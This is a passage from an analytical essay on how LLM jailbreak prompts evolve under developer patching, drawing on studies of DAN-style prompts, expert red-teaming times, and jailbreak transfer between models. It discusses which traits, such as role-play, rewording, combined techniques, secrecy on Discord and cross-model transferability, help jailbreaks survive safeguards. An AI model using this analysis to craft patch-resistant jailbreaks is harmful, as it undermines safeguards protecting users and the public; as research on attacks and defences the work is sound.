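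The mix of prompts also changed during the year. From September, most new jailbreaks came from websites such as FlowGPT, where many were long role-play stories, so the monthly average length could rise without anyone lengthening a prompt to get past a patch. As a rough check, the rank correlation between starting date and average length across the 11 largest families is only about 0.13. Prompts in the family that began on 10 February averaged 1,122 tokens, the longest of all, while those in a family that began in April averaged 328. The two that appeared last averaged 1,050 and 588. Prompts may still have grown within each family, but averages over a family's whole life would hide this.

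Longer prompts weren't clearly more effective. Shen and colleagues ranked prompts by length and by success rate and found a correlation of 0.156 between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The p-value was 0.257, so if length had no effect, a correlation at least this strong would appear about one time in four. They also note that the last families to appear were not necessarily more effective.

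This result does not rule out a modest effect. The p-value matches a sample of 55, the number of prompts Shen and colleagues tested from the large families. With so few prompts, only a correlation above about 0.27 would have been significant. The test also seems to have used the March snapshot, on which two thirds of the prompts already succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Extra text might matter more against a model that resists most prompts, such as the November snapshot, but they do not report the correlation for it.

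### How did users respond to the November patch?

The November 2023 snapshot is the best place to look for escalation because it is the one patch that clearly worked. The 55 prompts included the latest from each large family, and in five families that prompt dated from between 15 November and 18 December, after the snapshot's release. If users had quickly found stronger wording, some of these five prompts should have done well on the new model, but none of the 55 succeeded more than 47.7 per cent of the time.

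This doesn't show that users tried and failed. Software that requested GPT-3.5 without specifying a dated version kept getting the June snapshot until February 2024, so people writing prompts for such software may never have used the November model. Some of the late posts may also be copies of older prompts.

Shen and colleagues then used programs to reword the blocked prompts automatically. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose from 0.103 to between 0.269 and 0.388, and it took fewer than ten rewordings on average to beat a prompt's original score. The rate remained below the June figure of 0.671, which suggests that the safeguard recognised more than exact wording but did not cover every variation. Users could therefore recover part of what they had lost by rewording prompts, without inventing stronger ones.

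### Evidence from ordinary conversations

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) argue in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* that there has been no escalating arms race. They collected about 2.2 million conversations between people and chatbots from six public datasets and analysed a sample of 103,981. They used 12 measures of complexity, including the length of users' messages, the variety of their vocabulary, how much a compression program could shrink them and how predictable they were to a small language model.

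To compare jailbreaks with ordinary conversations they used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(jailbreak scores higher) − P(ordinary conversation scores higher),

where P is the probability for one conversation drawn at random from each group. A δ of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means that every jailbreak scores above every ordinary conversation. They treated anything smaller than 0.15 in either direction as negligible. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016, and only three exceeded the limit, all of them between successful jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. The largest was 0.20, for length, which means that the successful jailbreak was longer in about 60 per cent of pairs. The other two were vocabulary variety and compressibility. Both tend to fall as texts get longer, so the three results may reflect a single difference.

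Users' messages hardly changed in complexity or toxicity over time, but the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are stuck at a certain level of sophistication while safeguards improve.

Their definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion considerably. A program scored each message from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly how offensive it is. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the reply scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's side did. They classified all other conversations as normal, whatever the user was trying to do. This rule counts it as a jailbreak when a user swears at a chatbot and gets an obscene joke back, but misses a user who politely obtains instructions for fraud.

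Judging by Shen and colleagues' data, Creo and colleagues' rule would class nearly all successful uses of early DAN prompts as normal conversations or failed jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues scored replies with a different program but the same threshold, and found that only 0.01 per cent of replies to the Basic family of these prompts were toxic. The figure was over 22 per cent for a family that told the model to swear in every sentence.

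Mislabelling of this kind hides differences. Suppose real jailbreaks are much longer than ordinary messages (δ = 0.8) but make up only a tenth of the group labelled as jailbreaks, and the rest are ordinary messages that happen to be rude. The δ for the whole group is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which counts as negligible. Nobody knows the real proportion, but if it is low, a negligible result is to be expected.

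The trend over time comes only from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, because the other datasets had no dates or covered only short periods. The fall in toxicity in June 2023 is also hard to reconcile with the June snapshot's small effect on jailbreaks. OpenAI may have made its models' output less toxic that month without making the models much harder to jailbreak. The people using WildChat's chatbot may also have changed.

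Few of the conversations came from dedicated jailbreakers. Two general collections, WildChat and LMSYS, supplied nearly 90 per cent of the 2.2 million. Creo and colleagues also included contests at the hacker conference DEF CON and a website where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations, and they drew similar numbers of conversations from each dataset where they could. But most of the conversations they read in a sample from these sources were not jailbreak attempts. They did not include the Reddit forums and Discord servers where people developed jailbreaks.

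Creo and colleagues also infer that jailbreak complexity has natural limits because none of their complexity measures followed a power law. In a power law, which describes quantities such as city populations, extremely large values are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. The lack of a power law doesn't imply a limit, because other distributions, including the two alternatives they tested, also have no upper limit. Nor can a distribution at one time show whether its average will rise later. One of their measures, vocabulary variety, is a ratio that can never exceed 1, so it could not have followed a true power law.

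The study makes it fairly likely that the average user of a public chatbot did not write more elaborate messages over time. An average over all users would hardly reflect the 28 persistent accounts in Shen and colleagues' data, although those accounts could be driving any escalation. Complexity is also an imperfect measure of a prompt's strength, since a short prompt can work better than a long one. Liu and colleagues found that prompts disguising the question as a programming task did worst of the ten types they tested, partly because the model explained the program instead of answering the question.

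### How long do experts need?

Since 2024, researchers have begun to measure directly how much effort a jailbreak takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports how long expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the first model and over seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the institute has found a jailbreak for every system it has tested.

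The two times are for different tasks, since the testers used an already public attack on the first model but had to invent a new one for the second. If no public attack had worked on the first model, breaking it might have taken hours too. Still, the comparison suggests that the newer safeguards stopped the known attacks and forced the testers to find something else.

It is less clear that the second model was a new version of the first. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as one "between model generations", but the institute's report does not name the models or their developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives examples of recent models from different developers that took about 30 minutes and about five hours to jailbreak. A tenfold difference can therefore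 exist between companies' models without patching.

The subject of the request matters even more. Davies cites one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The 40-fold increase therefore applies only to one of the most heavily defended subjects.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and one reason is that the testers had been doing this work for two years and had presumably become faster. If a safeguard becomes 80 times harder to break while the testers become twice as fast, the measured time rises 40-fold. If both double, the time stays the same, which is the Red Queen effect again. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in 2026. This is close to the earlier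 seven hours but does not establish a plateau, because the subject was different and the testers had more experience.

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is a similar measure. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost above $14,200.

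Those two models may still have universal jailbreaks. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks is consistent with a success rate of up to about three in 1,000, and the test did not include new techniques. It is still useful for the question of escalation because it tried old techniques on current models. Those two models resisted a large number of earlier attacks, as an arms race predicts. The other two were easily broken by publicly available methods, so any steady strengthening of safeguards is limited to particular developers and is not industry-wide. FAR.AI did not test earlier versions of the models, so the results do not show whether their safeguards got stronger or weaker.

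### Which pattern do the records fit?

The records look most like an arms race for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Developers added safeguards that stopped the public attacks, and testers then found new attacks with more effort. Davies says his team of attackers came up with more sophisticated methods whenever defenders made progress, and he expects attacks to become more complex wherever dedicated people are trying hard. But his team is made up of professionals, and most of its methods don't circulate the way copied prompts do.

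The 2023 forum prompts show much less escalation. The models changed in steps, with one big improvement in November, while the prompts became longer without clearly becoming better. DAN 7.0 may have been a real advance on DAN 5.0, but a patch could also explain the difference in their scores. In these records, developers did most of the adapting, and users could often succeed by rewording their prompts. This falls short of an arms race, though Creo and colleagues' data are too weak to rule one out.

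Fluctuating selection has the least support so far, since nobody has reported a clear case of an old prompt that started working again. The old prompts and methods that Chu, Huang and their colleagues retested in 2024 and 2026 generally did worse on newer models. However, researchers tend to retest famous jailbreaks, which developers have the most reason to keep in their training data. An obscure prompt from 2023, unused for years, would be more likely to start working again.

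The outside events of the Court Jester hypothesis don't seem to explain the improvement in safeguards. If models resisted jailbreaks better merely because they were becoming more capable, the more capable models should be more resistant. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance in a public attack competition, and capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes stronger safeguards to the effort developers put into them. Commercial schedules could still determine when those safeguards appear.

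### The missing time-shift test

Each of these studies fills only part of a table of prompts and models from different dates:

| Study | Prompts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four versions of DAN, compared separately | One date |
| Shen and colleagues | A year's prompts, averaged together | Three snapshots |
| Creo and colleagues | Users' messages, month by month | Whatever model was in use that month |
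| UK AI Security Institute | One attack for each model | Two models |

Month-by-month records and the institute's paired tests mostly cover attacks on models from the same period, so adaptations in the attacks and the models can cancel out.

A first test of escalation might need no new prompts. Shen and colleagues tested the earliest and latest prompt of each large family on all three snapshots, and have published their data and code. These could show whether the later prompt in each family did better on the same model. If effectiveness had not changed, the later prompt would do better in at least nine of the 11 families only about 3 per cent of the time. Later prompts doing better on both the March and November snapshots would point to an arms race. If they did better only on the newer snapshot, users would have adapted to the new model with prompts that were less effective on the old one.

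A full test would need several prompts from each date, each dated by its first known post, and gaps of several lengths between the dates. Testing 20 prompts from each of four dates on four snapshots, with 40 questions asked five times each, would take 64,000 queries. Liu and colleagues paid $402 for 31,200 queries in 2023, so at those prices the test would cost about $825. Judging the answers reliably would cost much more, and the old snapshots would still have to be running.

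The UK AI Security Institute could run a version of this test for professional attacks. Its testers could try the jailbreak they invented for the second model on the first, and the public attack on the second. To check whether the safeguards got stronger or the testers got better, the institute could also have new testers of equal experience attack both models in random order. If they also needed about 40 times as long for the second model, stronger safeguards would explain the increase.

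## Which traits help a jailbreak prompt survive patching?

The forum prompts of 2023 kept changing without becoming clearly more effective, which is less surprising if users copied them for reasons other than how well they worked. A prompt can succeed by being copied or by getting forbidden answers, and a patch directly reduces only its success at getting those answers.

On the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, how widely a prompt was copied was only loosely related to how well it worked. Of the prompts that Shen and colleagues sampled from smaller families, 16 (12.4 per cent) worked more than 95 per cent of the time but attracted few copies. In the large families, 27 per cent worked that often. That figure may overstate their effectiveness, because prompts in one family share much of their wording and the high scorers could descend from a few good wrappers. The newest large families were not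 necessarily the most effective.

Users also have reasons to share a jailbreak that works badly. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, 28 per cent of respondents said they had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. Their main reasons were exploring its limits, entertainment and getting information it had refused to give. Of the 168 men who had done it, 85 wanted information, while 98 or 99 gave each of the other two reasons. Some people may not admit to wanting forbidden information, so the true gap could be smaller. Someone looking for entertainment may be happy with a prompt that works one time in three. Comments under shared jailbreaks often discuss whether they work, so users do care about this, but not all of them need a prompt to work reliably.

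### Usefulness for any question

Everyone who uses a model has a reason to copy a universal jailbreak. The best prompts of 2023 were close to universal. In each of the 13 subject areas that Shen and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5, the most effective prompt succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. This included illegal activity, where questions asked without a jailbreak succeeded 5 per cent of the time.

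The average prompt was much less universal, and sometimes it lowered the success rate. Questions about political lobbying succeeded 97 per cent of the time when asked directly, but 90 per cent of the time inside a jailbreak prompt. For financial advice the rate fell from 80 to 75 per cent. One prompt from the Exception family gave the model a character whose only interest was pleasing men. The model stayed in character and declined to write campaign emails, although it had written them when asked directly. Exception still became one of the 11 largest families, so a prompt can spread widely even if its use is narrow.

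Developers may also be more likely to patch a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's reward programme paid testers specifically for universal jailbreaks, and other developers presumably worry about them more than about a role-play prompt that only produces sexual stories. A narrow prompt might therefore outlast a universal one on the same model, but nobody seems to have compared them.

### Ease of use for amateurs

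Liu and colleagues sorted their 78 JailbreakChat prompts into three types. A prompt could belong to more than one:

| Type | What the prompt does | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Changes the setting, for example to a game or story, and still asks the forbidden question | 76 |
| Privilege escalation | Tries to get the model to drop its restrictions altogether | 14 |
| Attention shifting | Presents the request as a different task, such as translation | 5 |

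All but two of the study's 78 prompts (97 per cent) involved some form of pretending. Role-play, a narrower class, was nearly as common. Judging by the study's counts of attempts, 70 of the prompts (90 per cent) asked the model to play a character.

Liu and colleagues attribute the popularity of pretending to its ease. Anyone can invent a scene, whereas hiding a request in a translation task requires knowing two languages, and some forms of privilege escalation require knowledge of computing. Other evidence also indicates that most people who write jailbreaks are amateurs. Most accounts in Shen and colleagues' data shared only one jailbreak each. Yu, Liu and colleagues (*Don't Listen To Me*, 2024) had 92 people try to write jailbreaks and found that inexperienced participants often succeeded too.

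Easy techniques were not the most effective. On the six subjects that OpenAI restricted, the 70 role-play prompts succeeded 83 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, while the ten prompts that had the model imitate a more powerful system succeeded 91 per cent of the time. Another technique had the highest overall rate, 93.5 per cent, but only two prompts used it, so its ranking means little.

Being easy to use could still help a technique survive patching, because more people can repair it. Suppose a patch blocks two techniques. A thousand amateurs can write prompts of the first kind, and each has a 1 per cent chance of finding a version that works, so about ten will succeed. Only 20 experts can write prompts of the second kind, and each has a 5 per cent chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, so the technique dies out 36 per cent of the time.

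Role-play prompts are also somewhat protected because developers who block them risk refusing harmless requests too. But a technique that thousands of people use gives developers thousands of examples to train on.

### Several techniques in one prompt

Many prompts combine techniques. Liu and colleagues divided their three types into ten narrower patterns, and their counts average two patterns per prompt. Yu and colleagues used a stricter definition and labelled only 37 of 448 prompts as hybrids. Human judges scored the answers these prompts got from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

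| Category | Prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 37 | 0.29 |
| Imitating another AI system | 218 | 0.27 |
| Role-play | 141 | 0.24 |
| Disguised intent | 10 | 0.21 |
| Fixed form of response | 42 | 0.20 |

Hybrid prompts had the highest average score, and they were also the most effective category on GPT-4, the most resistant of the three models. But they led the largest category by only 0.02, and individual results varied greatly around the averages. The score also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless.

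More recent evidence shows no clear advantage to combining techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses recorded jailbreak attempts, most of which combined several techniques. DAN prompts, which the study classes as a combination of two, succeeded in 7 of 22 uses (32 per cent). Two techniques that people used on their own did about as well, succeeding in 12 of 41 uses (29 per cent) and 12 of 36 (33 per cent). With so few attempts, the study could easily miss a real difference of ten points in either direction.

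Combining techniques helps a jailbreak prompt survive patching if any one of them is enough for the prompt to work, but hurts if the prompt needs them all. Suppose developers have an independent 50 per cent chance of learning to counter each technique within a year. A prompt with one technique then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year. A prompt with two techniques has a 75 per cent chance if either is enough, because it fails only when developers counter both, and a 25 per cent chance if it needs both.

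Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They changed their most effective prompt one part at a time and tested each version on questions about misinformation. Removing either of two central instructions cut the success rate by almost half, while replacing them with shorter versions lowered it less. The parts therefore differed in importance, but a prompt that lost one of them would still work some of the time.

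A safeguard can also refuse whenever it recognises a technique, instead of removing the technique's effect, as the November 2023 snapshot seems to have done when it refused sums inside old jailbreak prompts. Each extra technique then gives the safeguard another chance to recognise the prompt, so the prompt with two techniques survives only 25 per cent of the time, even if either technique would have been enough on its own. Combining familiar techniques could therefore make a prompt more likely to fail after a patch, even though it made the prompt stronger before.

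### The idea behind the wording

Users can often change a prompt's words without weakening it. In the same test, changing the name of the character the model played made little difference. Yu and colleagues also report that many DAN variants differ only in this name and perform about equally well. A prompt like that has thousands of equivalent versions, and a safeguard that matches exact wording would have to cover each one separately.

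The November snapshot depended less on exact wording, but rewording still helped. When Shen and colleagues used programs to reword the most effective of the blocked prompts, its success rate rose from 0.477 to between 0.517 and 0.857, depending on the method. So the prompt that best resisted the patch could also be repaired by rewording alone. Yu and colleagues had an AI assistant revise 766 failed prompts and got harmful content with 729 of them. Those prompts had not necessarily failed because of a patch, and the study dates from early 2024, so the figure is better evidence of how easily prompts could be repaired then than of how current models behave.

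For this reason, patching may well favour prompts that still work when reworded. A prompt that works only in one exact form fails once that form is blocked, but users can keep a more flexible one going by putting the same idea in new words.

DAN's successes in *Guarding the Guardrails*, almost three years after Walker posted the first version, support the same conclusion. DAN succeeded at least once on every task people tried it on. However, some tasks were to get a model to reveal a secret word or its hidden instructions, which models may guard less consistently than dangerous information. DAN's seven successes in 22 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14 to 55 per cent.

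### Secrecy and exposure

Sharing a prompt publicly helps it spread but also lets developers see it, so some Discord users wanted prompts kept off public sites. With a simple model, we can work out when keeping prompts private would help.

Suppose a prompt gains *b* copies a day, and the developer patches it at a daily rate of m + kb². The constant *m* covers patches that would have come anyway, and *k* sets how much publicity adds. A prompt that faces a constant daily rate of patching lasts, on average, one divided by that rate. The expected number of copies over its life is therefore

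copies = b / (m + kb²).

With the invented values m = 0.01 and k = 0.0001, this gives:

| Copies a day | Daily rate of patching | Average life | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0104 | 96 days | 192 |
| 10 | 0.0200 | 50 days | 500 |
| 50 | 0.2600 | 4 days | 192 |

The quiet prompt lasts 25 times as long as the famous one but ends up with the same number of copies. The prompt in between ends up with the most. The best copying rate is √(m/k), which is 10 copies a day here. If the developer searched public forums harder and *k* rose fourfold, the best rate would fall to five copies a day, so closer monitoring should favour quieter prompts.

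This result depends on the patching rate rising with the square of *b*. That could happen if a developer had to come across a prompt and then decide that it was common enough to matter, with each step becoming more likely in proportion to *b*. If the patching rate instead rose only in proportion to *b*, for example as 0.01 + 0.001*b*, the expected copies would be 167, 500 and 833, and more publicity would always produce more copies.

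The model also assumes that a patch can arrive on any day. But developers release retrained models on particular dates, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a prompt appears on the day of one release, the next is 120 days away, and the developer will block only prompts with more than 500 copies by then. A prompt copied 50 times a day makes 6,000 copies before it is blocked. One copied four times a day has only 480 copies by the release and escapes the patch, but it needs 1,500 days to reach 6,000. When patches are rare, prompts that spread quickly from the start do better. Weekly filter updates fit the original model more closely.

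The model also assumes a constant rate of copying, although each copy can lead to more, which makes early copies count for more than late ones. It treats a patch as the permanent end of a prompt, so it leaves out users who reword the prompt or keep copying it anyway. It treats each prompt separately, although a patch against a public prompt can also block a related one that nobody posted. Finally, it assumes that developers learn about prompts from publicity, but a company that runs a chatbot can look for jailbreaks in its own traffic, where a prompt is visible even if nobody posts it on Reddit.

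There is little evidence that secrecy helps a jailbreak prompt survive patching. Anarchy, the family that took longest to leave Discord, was last seen 17 days after it reached Reddit. That timing would make sense if exposure led to patching, but the next model snapshot Shen and colleagues tested came out two months later, so a patch is not the obvious cause. The Basic family, which was public from the start, lasted 276 days in their records, compared with 159 for Anarchy.

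Discord supplied a large share of the strong but obscure prompts. Of the 16 that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time, eight came from Discord, six from websites and two from Reddit. Discord accounted for a third of all the jailbreaks in the collection, so a random draw of 16 would include eight or more from Discord about one time in eight. Two of the three prompts that still worked well after the November patch also came from Discord.

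In the preprint *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) also found that prompts from Discord succeeded more often. They collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, altered each in 71 ways and ran them on nine commercial models. About 2 per cent of all attempts succeeded, compared with 2.8 per cent of those based on Discord prompts. The Discord servers were public, so secrecy does not explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to live collaboration, which lets users test and improve a prompt together within minutes.

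These figures may be unreliable. The preprint also reports success rates of 11 and 17 per cent for two risk groups that together include every prompt, so the overall rate can't be 2 per cent unless successes were counted differently. Altering the prompts 71 times must also have spoiled many of them, so the low rate doesn't show how well they worked as posted.

### Does a loss of quality still weed out prompts?

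A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, as the disguised requests that got past Anthropic's older filters did. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths and biology, and then jailbreaking them. This avoided having to grade harmful answers. All the jailbreaks they tested got the models to answer maths questions again, but accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent. If users abandon prompts that give them wrong answers, such losses should remove many jailbreaks from circulation even without a patch.

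In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether this still holds for stronger models. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and science questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined user would. They report the loss relative to the model's normal accuracy, so a drop from 80 per cent correct without a jailbreak to 60 per cent with one is a loss of 25 per cent.

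Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost 33.1 per cent on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7 per cent when set to think as long as possible before answering. Some of the improvement comes from that setting, not the model itself. The loss did not fall steadily on every set of questions.

Most of these jailbreaks are unlike the prompts on Reddit, since 19 of the 28 disguised the text in some kind of code. Much of the quality loss occurred because weaker models could not decode it. Among the others, those that used role-play or inserted instructions had only single-digit losses on every model above Haiku 4.5. These resemble the handwritten prompts that people share, so on current models a loss of quality probably does little to eliminate those prompts. Users would struggle to notice such a small loss, especially when they can't check the answer, and accuracy hardly matters for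 insults or stories.

Jailbreaks' effect on answer quality still matters for requests that need long chains of reasoning. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards lost 40 per cent on average. Jailbreaks that added more text to the question also tended to cause larger losses.

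Loss of accuracy also matters when a jailbreak has to get past a filter. Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's current filters with 25 harmful biology requests, and most got almost none of the requests through. Some elaborate codes got 52 to 92 per cent through but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An automated attack got 92 to 100 per cent through and reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. People who disguise requests by hand therefore still have to choose between evading the filter and getting a good answer, while attackers with the resources to run an automated search may not.

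The study is limited because all the models come from one developer and the questions used to measure quality were harmless stand-ins for harmful ones. It also measured quality separately from success, so jailbreaks that no longer work on a model still count towards the average. The 28 jailbreaks are not limited to those that survived patching.

### Prompts that nobody recorded

All the evidence about circulating prompts comes from prompts that somebody shared. Even the clearest finding, that 76 of 78 prompts used pretending, may therefore show only what people try first. Suppose people write 1,000 prompts, 950 of which use pretending, and 8 per cent of each kind work well enough for someone to post. The collection will contain 76 pretending prompts and four others, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found, although pretending has no advantage in this example.

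Cleaning the data makes survivorship bias worse. Yu and colleagues removed prompts with negative votes because the votes suggested that the prompts did not work, and Liu and colleagues kept only prompts that they had checked. Such filtering makes sense for studying how jailbreaks work, but patched prompts tend to collect complaints, so it can remove the failed prompts that survivors need to be compared with. Even if every remaining prompt combines two techniques, the prompts that stopped working may have combined two as well.

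Secret prompts are even harder to study. Shen and colleagues found their six Discord servers through a public directory, so these servers are the least private of the places where people share prompts privately. These collections would miss a jailbreak that ten friends have used quietly since 2023, which would be the best evidence that secrecy helps a prompt survive, and they would also miss private prompts that stopped working after a week.

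## Does patching favour jailbreaks that work on many models?

A universal jailbreak gets one model to answer many forbidden questions, while a transferable one works on many models. One prompt might get GPT-4 to answer anything but fail on Google's Gemini, and another might work on ten models but only get them to swear. Patching one developer's model leaves other developers' models unchanged, so a transferable prompt can still work on them. A prompt that worked only on the patched model no longer works at all, however many questions it used to unlock.

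Patching might therefore favour transferable prompts, but biological theory on the same problem in parasites suggests that this holds only under certain conditions.

### Specialists and generalists

A parasite's host range is the set of host types it can infect. Specialists infect few types and generalists infect many. Generalists don't always outcompete specialists, because a change that helps a parasite enter one host's cells often makes it worse at entering another's. Vaccine makers have used this effect by growing human viruses in animal cells for many generations, until the viruses grew well in those cells and poorly in people.

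Suppose a specialist succeeds with probability s against its own type of host and never against others, while a generalist succeeds with probability g against every type. If the specialist's host makes up a share h of the population and parasites meet hosts at random, the generalist spreads faster when

g > s·h.

When s is 0.9 and g is 0.6, the generalist outperforms the specialist if the specialist's host makes up less than two thirds of the population. Mixed populations therefore favour generalists.

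Uniform populations also suffer larger outbreaks. Suppose each case of a specialist disease would infect three more hosts if every host were susceptible. In a population of four equally common types, only one of them susceptible, each case causes 0.75 new ones on average and the outbreak dies away. If the whole population is the susceptible type, the standard epidemic model predicts that about 94 per cent of hosts eventually catch the disease. In 1970, about 85 per cent of American maize carried the same inherited weakness to southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that destroyed roughly 15 per cent of that year's crop.

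Most parasites meet their hosts at random, but users choose which model to try a prompt on. Somebody who wants to jailbreak GPT-4 looks for a prompt that others have used on GPT-4, and FlowGPT's labels made such prompts easy to find. A specialist prompt can therefore do well even when many models are in use, because few people try it on the wrong one.

Patching can also favour prompts that work on many models, because each developer patches separately. Suppose each of three developers independently has a 60 per cent chance of blocking a given prompt within a year. A prompt that works on only one of their models has a 40 per cent chance of still working at the end of the year, while one that works on all three has a 78 per cent chance of still working on at least one (1 − 0.6³).

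This advantage disappears if the developers all block the same prompts at once, which could happen if they train on the same material. For example, Tülu 3, a published recipe for training models, includes jailbreaks collected from real users (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026). Models that different developers train with it will tend to resist the same prompts.

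### ChatGPT prompts on other models

Users wrote most of the 2023 forum prompts for use on ChatGPT, but Shen and colleagues also tried the 55 prompts from the large families on other developers' models. These included Google's PaLM2, ChatGLM from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Vicuna, an open model from the research group LMSYS.

| Model | All subjects, bare questions | All subjects, average jailbreak | All subjects, best jailbreak | Illegal activity, bare questions | Illegal activity, average jailbreak |
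|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March) | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.053 | 0.517 |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 | 0.013 | 0.544 |
| PaLM2 | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 | 0.127 | 0.493 |
| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 | 0.113 | 0.468 |
| Vicuna | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 | 0.067 | 0.526 |

The best prompts succeeded 91 to 97 per cent of the time on the three models from outside OpenAI, but the best prompt was not the same on all three. The most successful prompt on PaLM2 came from the Advanced family and the most successful on Vicuna from the Toxic family, so a user would have had to try many of the 55 prompts on each model to find the best one.

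The average prompt did much worse, raising the success rate on PaLM2 only from 0.528 to 0.555. This small gain combines two opposite effects. PaLM2 refused most questions about illegal activity when they were asked without a jailbreak, and on these the average jailbreak raised success by 37 percentage points, compared with 46 on GPT-3.5. On political lobbying, which PaLM2 discussed freely, jailbreaks lowered success from 0.987 to 0.723. The prompts therefore transferred fairly well on questions that a model would otherwise refuse.

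There was also no visible trade-off between a prompt's success on one model and its success on another. A third of the prompts that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 did so on GPT-4 too. If there were a trade-off, prompts that did this well on both models should be rare.

### Why would one prompt work on two models?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a general rule about when jailbreaks transfer between models. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to each of 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 inputs on 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Each model answered every input ten times, and a judging program scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

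They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and counted it as a success on another model if the best of the ten answers there scored at least 0.5. A prompt that gets one answer scored 0.8 and nine refusals has a strength of 0.08 but still counts as a success, because a user who keeps trying would get the answer.

They also measured how alike the models' internal representations were, meaning the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each text. These lists can't be compared directly because they differ in length and arrangement from one model to another. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which texts each model places close together. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its numbers for the end of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through the model's layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 others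 with the closest numbers and counted a link to each. The similarity of two models is

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the models' sets of links. The top of the fraction counts the links that both models have and the bottom counts those that at least one has. If two models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, they have 140 different links per prompt between them, and their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two unrelated models would agree on about one neighbour in 100 by chance, a similarity of about 0.005. Few pairs in the study scored above 0.5. The prompts were harmless so that the measure would not depend on the models' refusals.

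Angell and colleagues also asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They measured the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a prompt that failed on the second, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Strength predicted success well for every pair of very similar models, but for dissimilar pairs it sometimes predicted well and sometimes poorly.

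The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that it strengthens with size. But only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 pairs, three of which join closely related 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The measure also compares how prompts rank, not how many succeed. If a second model resisted all but the ten strongest prompts, the score would be almost perfect even though very few prompts had transferred.

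To find out whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained models to imitate the harmless answers of models from other families. In one of the three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the imitator had not been trained on any of that model's answers to forbidden questions. But similarity and transfer rose along different courses during training, so the imitators may also have changed in ways that the similarity score does not capture.

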